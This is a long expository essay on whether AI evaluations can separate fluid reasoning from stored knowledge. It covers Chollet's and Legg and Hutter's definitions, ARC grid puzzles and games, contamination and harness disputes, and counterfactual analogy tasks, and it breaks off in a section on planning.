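# Separating fluid intelligence from crystallized knowledge in AI evaluation

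## What the distinction means and how it has been defined for machines

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems for which one has no learned method. Crystallized knowledge is the facts, skills and procedures one has already learned and can apply. Psychologists have used this distinction to describe people since the 1940s, and AI researchers have adopted it because a system can score well on an exam using either. A system that has only stored the answers will fail once the problems change, while one that can work them out may cope. But today's language models have learned from much of what humans have written, so it is hard to find a problem that is definitely new to them, and whether any test can measure fluid intelligence on its own remains an open question.

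### Fluid and crystallized ability in people

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" in 1943, in a paper on testing adult intelligence, and returned to the theory in 1963. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reprints the original definitions. Cattell described fluid ability as a "purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations", whether the things related are new or old. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits "long established in a particular field". Fluid ability originally produced these habits, but they no longer require insight.

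Much of this came from Donald Hebb, who had been testing patients after brain surgery. After a right temporal lobectomy, one man scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests but below the mean on non-verbal ones, such as copying patterns with blocks. Combining these results into a single intelligence score would have hidden the difference.

A typical fluid item is a matrix puzzle, in which abstract figures in a grid change by some rule from left to right and from top to bottom, and the test-taker picks the missing figure. A typical crystallized item asks what a word means. Many problems can draw on either ability, depending on what the solver has already learned. Cattell's student John Horn gave this example. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone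 who has learned algebra writes an equation and gets 100. A child who has never seen algebra might also get 100 by noticing that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, since half wear two and half wear none.

People who do well on tests of fluid intelligence tend to do well on tests of crystallized knowledge. Cattell explained this with investment theory, which holds that people use fluid ability to learn. A child who quickly sees how things relate learns more from each lesson, so an adult's knowledge partly reflects past fluid ability. It also depends on interest, memory, time and the chance to learn (Scherrer, Breit and Preckel, 2024, *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*).

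Fluid and crystallized ability can be correlated and still be distinct. In *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018) cite studies in which several factors fit people's test scores better than one general factor does. They also note that fluid ability declines from young adulthood on, while crystallized knowledge holds steady or grows. Opponents of the theory reply that, in practice, fluid ability correlates very closely with the general factor, and that crystallized ability adds little beyond that factor.

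The causal part of investment theory has weaker support. Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 German pupils twice, a year apart, and found that pupils with higher fluid ability at the start did not gain significantly more crystallized knowledge. A year is short, and most earlier studies that tested for the effect did find it, but Scherrer and colleagues judged the longitudinal evidence as a whole to be largely inconclusive. A rival account, mutualism, holds that the abilities help each other grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* cites work that found an effect only in the opposite direction from Cattell's prediction, with knowledge contributing to later reasoning.

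### What pretraining does to the word "new"

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Before anyone uses the model, its developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This stage is called pretraining.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews what researchers have found inside trained networks. It reports that models store some passages word for word and rely on shallow statistics about which words follow which, but also contain compact internal procedures that work on cases outside the training data. In a phenomenon called grokking, a network that for a long time seems only to memorize its examples suddenly starts to get unseen examples right, typically while its internal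 workings become simpler.

A pretrained model could have produced a correct answer by recalling a stored passage, applying a procedure learned in training, or working it out on the spot. A tester can usually make a fair guess at what a person's schooling has covered, but for a model the tester would have to search the training text for the problem itself, its paraphrases and translations, and every differently worded problem with the same solution. A search for matching words would miss some of these.

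### Chollet: intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, then at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence that puts this difficulty at its centre. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge of that task.
2. They can also raise it by supplying more training data.
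3. Neither purchase need make the system any better at situations that it and its developers did not foresee.
4. Intelligence lies in handling such situations, so skill at a known task does not by itself show intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, illustrates the first premise. Its makers learned how to build a chess machine, but neither the machine nor what they learned applied to much besides similar board games. For the second premise, Chollet imagines a lookup table that answers each input with the response stored for the most similar past input. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would still be useless on inputs slightly different from those it had stored. A real example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once it was open to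 the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise, but Chollet needs only a modest version of it, that priors and data *can* produce skill without generality. The lookup table is enough to establish that. Chollet also made the riskier, empirical claim that the deep learning systems of 2019 were much like lookup tables. Grokking is a reason to doubt that this holds for every trained network. Chollet allowed that deep learning might turn out to generalize more strongly, but denied that a high score at a game could show it.

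A person's skill is usually good evidence of their intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities they could also have applied to other things. This is an example of investment theory, which treats a person's knowledge as evidence of the ability used to acquire it. But a machine's knowledge may only be evidence of clever engineers or a large data set.

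Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses. With some of the indices left out, the formula is:

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

Several of the terms are based on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. Because a program is itself a string, we can also measure the length of the shortest solution to a task, and how much of that solution someone would still have to write if they already had another program.

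- Scope is the set of tasks *T* over which the average runs. Each task has a skill threshold, θ, at which it counts as solved, and a value, ω, which the evaluator chooses. For a measure of human-like intelligence, tasks that mean nothing in human life get a value of zero.
- *C* is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback from which the system learns, and *P* with the subscript *C* is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system that learns the task only some of the time loses credit.
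- *GD* is generalization difficulty. Take the shortest program that solves the task under test conditions. *GD* is the fraction of it that is still missing when one has the starting system and the shortest program that was perfect in training. (Chollet's prose calls this the fraction "explained" by them, but the formula gives the part left over.)
- *P* stands for priors, what the system knows about the task before it gets any experience of it. It is the fraction of the solution that the starting system already supplies.
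- *E* is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, added up step by step and measured against the length of the solution. If a slow learner needs to meet the same information several times, it counts each time, so *E* can be larger than 1.

Generalization difficulty (*GD*) measures how far the shortest rule that fits the training data falls short of what the test requires. Chollet gives a small example with two training points on a line, −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero", but this rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

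In an example with invented numbers, two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. System A's priors and experience add up to 0.3, which gives 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.0. System B's add up to 1.2, which gives 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. The two would score equally on a test of skill alone, but on Chollet's measure, A is four times as intelligent on this task. The example uses the same generalization difficulty for both systems for simplicity, but it depends partly on the starting system and would normally differ. If B had more of the solution built in, its generalization difficulty would be lower and the gap would be wider. A system that starts with the whole solution has nothing left to generalize to, so it scores zero however well it performs.

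Only *relevant* information enters the ratio. A model that has read a million cookery books pays almost nothing for them on a geometry puzzle.

### Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence

An earlier definition measures performance and leaves the denominator out. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through dozens of definitions by psychologists and others and boiled them down to one: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is:

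$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Each μ is an environment that a computer could simulate and that returns an observation and a reward after every action. (*E* is now the set of all such environments, not experience, as it was for Chollet.) *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. *K* is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

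The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent agent predicts 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the definition.

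Deep Blue does badly on this measure too, because chess is one rather complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. But the sum subtracts nothing for what the agent knew at the start. An agent that enters a maze with a map in memory scores at least as well as one that has to explore, and usually better, because the explorer loses reward while it searches.

That is a little surprising, because Legg and Hutter discuss Cattell's distinction and write that solving a hard problem immediately "is a matter of experience, rather than intelligence". They rely on breadth to separate the two, since no agent can have a prepared answer for every environment. This works well for a chess computer, but less well for a pretrained system, whose preparation was itself very broad.

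Both definitions are worth knowing. Universal intelligence measures what an agent can achieve, which is probably what matters to someone asking whether a system is useful or dangerous. Chollet's measure is much closer to fluid intelligence because it captures how little the system needed to get there. Legg and Hutter also want a scale that favours no species. Chollet thinks that is hopeless and compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can learn to swim, climb and play basketball but would not survive long on Venus, and fitness tests are no worse for ignoring such conditions.

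Neither formula yields an exact number for a real system, since both depend on algorithmic complexity, which no general procedure can compute. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for a string requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and present their work as a definition that practical tests can only approximate, using a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and add that building a test from it is not straightforward.

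Another problem with Chollet's formula, which Gurevich (2024) points out in *On a measure of intelligence*, is that generalization difficulty is a ratio of two program lengths, and program lengths depend on the programming language. If the lengths are 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language where both programs are a million units longer, the ratio is 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or nearly 1, so the same task goes from trivial to almost maximally difficult. Agreeing on a sensible language would help, but it would not make the lengths computable, and Gurevich adds that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of them. He concludes that the mathematics can offer Chollet little more than inspiration. That seems fair, though the formula is still useful as a list of what to control when comparing two systems.

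### The inseparability objection

Even if someone solved the computability problem, one could still object to applying any of this to language models on the grounds that fluid intelligence and crystallized knowledge cannot be separated in a pretrained model. The objection has a measurement form and a constitutive form.

The measurement form of the objection is that nobody can state the priors and experience of a pretrained model, so the denominator of Chollet's ratio, which adds the two, is unknown. Chollet partly concedes this, writing that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be "generally impractical" for any system. It is also unclear whether pretraining counts as priors or experience. In Chollet's scheme an intelligent system produces skill programs, and one of his examples of a system is a training algorithm, with the finished network as its skill program. On that reading, pretraining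 is experience, and the finished model is a product of intelligence but has none itself. But a finished model can still adapt to a task that a user gives it. If it counts as the system for that reason, everything it took from pretraining becomes priors. Because priors cannot exceed 1 and experience can, the same model may get different scores under the two readings.

The deeper, constitutive form of the worry is that reasoning procedures are themselves learned. Someone who splits a strange puzzle into cases, or tries a smaller version first, is using methods learned long ago. "Fluid" performance would then be crystallized skill at a higher level, and there would be nothing separate to measure. Even the child in Horn's hospital may have learned averaging somewhere. Beckmann and Queloz provide evidence for the premise, since the networks they describe acquire general procedures from training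 along with facts. But they conclude that such procedures can amount to a kind of understanding. The worry applies to people too. Investment theory requires fluid ability to come first, but the studies in which knowledge contributes to reasoning suggest that the order is less clear-cut.

In his 2019 paper, Chollet replies to the measurement form by proposing that the test's design control novelty, which leaves less need to inventory what the system knows. If nothing the system has stored fits the task, the amount it has stored hardly matters. The test tasks must be unknown to the system and its developers, and nobody should be able to generate practice tasks at will. The designers must list the priors that the tasks assume and should keep them close to core knowledge, the basic notions of objects, agents, number and geometry that humans seem to have innately or very early. Chollet followed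 these rules when he built the first ARC benchmark, a set of coloured-grid puzzles.

This is a good reply, but Chollet also writes that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. Pretrained models do not meet this condition, because a model trained on a large part of the internet has more than core knowledge. Giving it the test anyway assumes that the extra knowledge is irrelevant to the puzzles, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

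The paper responds to the constitutive form by distinguishing between kinds of priors. Knowledge about the world needs to be controlled for, but priors about *how to learn* do not, because Chollet considers them part of the intelligence being tested. By extension, a general method of reasoning would count in a system's favor even if it came from training. Chollet admits in a footnote that where to draw the line is subjective, and that the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could fall on either side. The formula does not make this distinction, because *P* includes the whole starting system.

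A better answer, though, is to use the formula to treat the distinction as a matter of degree. A stored solution to one kind of puzzle supplies most of the program needed to solve it, whereas a general habit, such as checking a guess against every example, supplies very little, and the rest has to come from working on the puzzle. Learned reasoning is then compatible with the distinction, as long as a large part of each solution was not there beforehand. But this turns the constitutive form back into the measurement form, because it requires measuring how large that part was, and nobody knows how to calculate this for a pretrained model.

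## Puzzles designed so that stored knowledge does not help

### The grid puzzles

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, alongside his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, green cells on a black background form crooked lines, some of which close into loops. In each output, the black cells inside the loops turn yellow and nothing else changes. Solving it requires the notions of inside and outside, but no algebra, vocabulary or facts. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle.

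The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the benchmarks, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) why this design should defeat memorization. Every puzzle has its own rule, so there is no stored answer to look up. A handful of examples is too few for a system that needs masses of data to learn statistical patterns. Because the puzzles assume only core knowledge, training on more text should not help.

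This design worked for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by program search, generating candidate programs and keeping those that reproduced the given examples. Language models became much larger over those five years but still did badly.

But a puzzle's rule can be unique even if the concepts it combines are not. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, observes that every concept needed for the public evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The evaluation puzzles are new mostly in how they combine these concepts, so a system that has practised enough combinations may have little left to work out.

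### The dispute of 2024

In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a language model stores a huge number of patterns and small procedures and retrieves whichever fits the prompt, but cannot adapt by putting together a new one when none fits. His main evidence was the models' poor ARC scores. Patel objected that people also rely heavily on memorized patterns, and that larger models keep succeeding at things smaller ones could not do. Others who expected scale to produce general intelligence made similar objections.

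Within days, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research responded with an experiment, described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. He ran each program on the puzzle's examples and used the ones that gave the right outputs to answer the test. This solved about half of the public evaluation puzzles.

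GPT-4o did far worse when it had to answer directly, as Chollet would have predicted. But there are so many possible Python programs that 8,000 random ones would almost never include the right rule, so the model's guesses must have been well fitted to puzzles it had not seen. Chollet had long recommended combining neural networks with program search. The experiment therefore does little to undermine his claim about the model on its own, but it shows that a fairly simple system built around the model could adapt.

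### OpenAI's o3

The claim about models on their own was challenged in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Chollet reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, hidden puzzles that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. GPT-4o had scored about 5%. ARC Prize first estimated that the smaller run cost about $20 a puzzle. At the same rate, the larger run would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle, but ARC Prize later thought the true figure might be closer to $30,000.

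Chollet called this a real advance in adapting to new tasks. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, much as Greenblatt's system searched through programs. He said o3 was not generally intelligent, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and that nobody had tested a version without that training. Defenders usually reply that the training puzzles exist to teach the format and the basic concepts, and that the hidden puzzles have different rules.

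OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained the version of o3 released in April 2025 on ARC puzzles. That model scored 53% at its medium setting, so direct practice on ARC cannot explain the whole jump from 5%. The score cannot be used to measure how much practice helped the earlier version, because the released model also had less compute.

### Does learning during the test count?

Greenblatt's search and o3's long reasoning are both forms of test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its behaviour to suit the task. Test-time training does this more literally, by updating the model's weights on the examples given with a test puzzle. In the ARC Prize 2024 competition, it reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 set.

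Chollet's criterion counts only priors and experience, not computation. It therefore does not penalize Greenblatt's 8,000 guesses or o3's expensive runs, even though one might feel that a clever person does not work this way.

Most of these systems relied heavily on priors. The 2020 winner assembled its programs from operations that a person had written for such puzzles, which meant that much of each solution existed before the search began. Greenblatt's system started with GPT-4o's knowledge of programming. The leading users of test-time training trained their models on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles before training them on the examples in the test. All of these systems adapted, but it is hard to say how much.

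Some solvers start with much less prior knowledge. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program search that uses no neural network and is guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles from March 2025 that take people about five minutes each. The score is low, but the system's priors are close to the ones the test is supposed to assume.

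CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu published in 2025, also uses no training puzzles. For each puzzle, it starts a network of 76,000 weights from random values and trains it on that puzzle alone to find the shortest description of the grids. It solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Its designers built in some helpful assumptions, such as that a rule usually still holds when the grid is rotated or its colours are swapped. Even so, this is probably the cleanest result on ARC by Chollet's criterion, because the network learns from only one puzzle and has few built-in assumptions.

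Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, scores higher than CompressARC. It has 7 million weights, was not pretrained on text, and repeatedly passes its draft answer through the same small network. It reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde got 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 set with another small network trained from scratch, for 67 cents. But both networks get much more relevant training data than CompressARC does. They learn from the whole collection of public puzzles, including the examples (though not the answers) from the puzzles they are tested on.

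The small solvers are good evidence that a system can solve many of the puzzles without training on internet text. Testers who give the puzzles to a pretrained model assume that this training gives it no advantage, but the small solvers are not evidence for that.

### Contamination

The ARC Prize Foundation now thinks that stored knowledge did help models solve its puzzles. It had kept the official test puzzles secret, which prevents a model from memorizing the answers. But the secret puzzles resemble the public ones, and computers can check solutions automatically. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, keep the reasoning that worked, train on it, and repeat this millions of times. Any test puzzle will then resemble one the model has practised. In terms of Chollet's formula, priors have gone up and generalization difficulty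 has gone down, so a higher score need not mean more intelligence. The foundation believes this happened with the leading reasoning models, whether or not anyone intended it.

Its published evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received each grid as an array of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning used green for 3 and magenta for 6, the same colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

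This is convincing evidence that Gemini 3 had been exposed to ARC material, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The puzzles and plenty of discussion about them have been online since 2019, so a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages without practising on any invented puzzles. To show that practice had replaced adaptation, someone would have to give the same model equally hard puzzles unlike ARC and measure how far its score fell.

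The competition results are consistent with the foundation's explanation but do not prove it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was 24%, at 20 cents a puzzle. A team from the chipmaker NVIDIA achieved it using computer-generated puzzles and test-time training. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. These entries were tested on hidden puzzles and could run offline, so they were not retrieving answers or querying a larger model. Chen's score could reflect better coverage of the kinds of rule that ARC uses or better methods of adapting, and the score alone cannot distinguish between them. But since the 2025 winners already relied on generated puzzles, it would be surprising if coverage had played no part.

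### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is designed to make practice less useful. It consists of 135 small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. This test is a rough, practical use of the program lengths in Chollet's formula. They also designed the 110 hidden games to be unlike the 25 public ones.

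For each level that a system completes, the score is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI took. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needs 50, it scores 4%, which is the lowest score for a finished level in official runs because ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human count. Later levels carry more weight, and thinking does not lower the score.

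Counting actions is the closest any ARC benchmark has come to measuring what Chollet calls experience, because each action gives the player new information about the game. But the count excludes whatever the system knew or had practised before its first move.

Scores stayed near zero for a few months and then rose very quickly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% when the foundation reviewed 160 of their runs, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The table gives ARC Prize's leaderboard results, with the December figures from Faisal. The two right-hand columns refer to different harnesses, meaning the software around a model in a test that controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it has.

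| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### The harness dispute

ARC Prize began with a policy of giving every model the same minimal harness, because a more elaborate one can contain its designers' own understanding of the games, which the test would then measure instead of the model's. Researchers at Duke University built a more elaborate harness while working with a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

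In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the benchmark's official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to figure out the game again each turn. Bigio and Sanders switched on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, one that retains the reasoning and one, called compaction, that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

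Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The scores don't support the headline's claim, because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the leaderboard's hidden games, which are harder.

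ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter uses the developer's own system for preserving reasoning and compacting the record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, at a cost of $18,817, and 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

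With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, a difference the harness cannot explain. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects to comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, but the paper's title overstates the harness's role.

The adapter score seems the better measure of fluid intelligence. The adapter preserves what Astra worked out while playing that game, and learning a game consists of working things out and building on them. A person who lost their train of thought after every move would play terribly, but that wouldn't show they were unable to learn. ARC Prize replies that a future general intelligence should manage with visible notes alone. Perhaps it should, but deciding what to write down is a separate skill, and a low score with the standard harness may reflect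 a lack of that skill rather than a failure to understand the game.

### What "humans score 100%" means

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize describes this as surpassing human parity, though how impressive that is depends on the baseline.

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 with the statement that humans can solve 100% of the games while the best AI scores below 1%. The 100% is the share of games that people can solve, not the score of a typical person. About ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one of the public games solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. Across all the public games, which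 are the easier ones, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%.

The AI half of the comparison used the squared action score, a much stricter measure. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48% on the public games by that measure, which is not very far above the 38.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol got on the same games. *momom2's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous critic, calls the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measures to get the result they wanted. That is too harsh, since the foundation published the data and the rule for including games. But the slogan misled anyone who took it to mean that an ordinary person gets full marks.

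The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but found that this rewarded luck. Scoring 100% therefore means needing no more actions than a typical successful player on every level of every game, which is well above what the average tester did. This makes Astra's result more impressive than "human parity" suggests, at least in the number of actions.

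The testers, however, had no training on these games, and ARC Prize did not report what OpenAI had trained Astra on. The foundation had warned that a developer could train a model on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, as with the grid puzzles. The best evidence that Astra was learning and not just remembering is the record of its play. In one maze game, using a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against the screen. Recall alone would not produce a model of one particular game and correct it during play. But ARC Prize picked this example because it stood out, and a model that had practised on hundreds of similar games might work the same way with fewer corrections.

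## Familiar tasks changed so that memory misleads

Astra's scores are hard to interpret because outsiders do not know what it practised on. One way around this is to take a task that a model has certainly practised, such as addition, and change one convention so that the reasoning stays the same but the memorized answer is wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) calls these counterfactual tasks. One example is arithmetic in base 9, where a column carries over at nine instead of ten. Ordinarily 15 + 26 is 41, but in base 9 it is 42. Anyone who understands carrying can work out both answers, but memorizing ordinary sums only gives 41.

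Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 altered versions of tasks in logic, programming, drawing and other areas. The models beat chance on most of them but did worse than on the normal versions. This suggested that their skill came at least partly from procedures that work only under the usual conventions. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are outdated, but researchers still use the design.

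The drop in score measures how much memory had contributed only if the altered task is no harder for someone who solves it by reasoning. Suppose a model gets 90% of ordinary sums right and 50% of sums in base 9. Memory may not account for the whole 40-point difference, because base 9 is harder for almost everyone, since people have to suppress a habit at every step. Better experiments therefore test people on both versions as well and check whether the model's score falls further than theirs. Even then, a change that barely affects people's scores may lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to memory.

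### The dispute over analogies

Letter-string analogies illustrate this design well. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moved one step along the alphabet. Now suppose the alphabet has been shuffled so that it contains the stretch "b f z t n j" and ends in "p d i c s e". If "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", what should "p d i c" become? The rule is the same, but the letter after c is now s, so the answer is "p d i s". A solver that falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer "p d i d".

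In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 students problems in the ordinary alphabet, and GPT-3 did better overall. It also beat 40 students on digit matrices, a text version of the matrix puzzles that psychologists use to test fluid intelligence. The digit matrices were new, so GPT-3 could not have memorized the answers. Webb and colleagues concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without any direct training.

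Damian Hodel and Jevin West challenged this in *Response* (2023), using the shuffled alphabet above. Lewis and Mitchell then ran a more systematic version with 263 people and three GPT models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with an ordered list of symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75% correct, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

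These people also beat the models on problems in the ordinary alphabet, and they did better on the simplest problems than the students in the original study. Whether a model reached human level therefore depended partly on which people took the test.

The contrast was less clear on harder problems. When the second string also differed from the first in some other way, such as running backwards or having every letter doubled, people's accuracy fell to 36% on average, close to GPT-3's 33%. Unfamiliar symbols badly hurt people's accuracy too.

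*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) replies that the shuffled alphabets exposed a weakness in counting. On this account, a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and language models are known to count badly. Webb and colleagues gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the positions, worked out the rule itself, and did about as well as people. It did equally well with a freshly shuffled alphabet, so its success did not depend on having memorized the published problems.

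Lewis and Mitchell replied that the problems don't require counting, since a solver can see that s comes after c in the shuffled alphabet without knowing that c is the 24th letter. They had also checked that the models could name the letter before or after a given one, and GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time, even when the alphabet was shuffled.

The reply shows that GPT-4 could do more than repeat habits from the ordinary alphabet. It doesn't show that counting was the obstacle, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than code. The prompt for the plain version demanded an answer with no explanation, while the version with code usually reasoned at length before answering. The improvement could have come from the reasoning, the code or both, and testing a version that reasoned without code would have helped to separate the two. Still, the counting explanation fits one result.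 The version with code failed nine of the ten problems of one type, and on those nine it had not used code to measure the gap between letters.

Counting is also a poor explanation for GPT-4's results on Lewis and Mitchell's altered digit matrices. Moving the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random position cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the blank was, so it had not misunderstood the format. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed accuracy for GPT-4 or for people. So at least some of what GPT-4 did with these matrices carried over to unfamiliar material, but not to an unfamiliar layout.

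Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts and left reasoning models for later work. Their results are good evidence that the GPT models of the time were brittle when they answered immediately. Today's reasoning models work through a problem before answering by default, which GPT-4 was instructed not to do, so the same gap may not remain.

### Planning puzzles in disguise

Planning research has a longer run of results, from early language models to recent ones, much of it from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argued that language models perform "approximate retrieval", recombining remembered material instead of deriving answers. He compared them to job candidates asked why manhole covers are round. The answer may have shown how well a candidate could reason the first time an interviewer asked,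 but now it mostly shows whether the candidate has practised interview questions.

He also divided planning into two parts: knowing which actions are possible and what they do, and assembling those actions into a plan that works. Language models are good at the first part, which is close to crystallized knowledge, and people easily mistake a plausible list of steps for a working plan.

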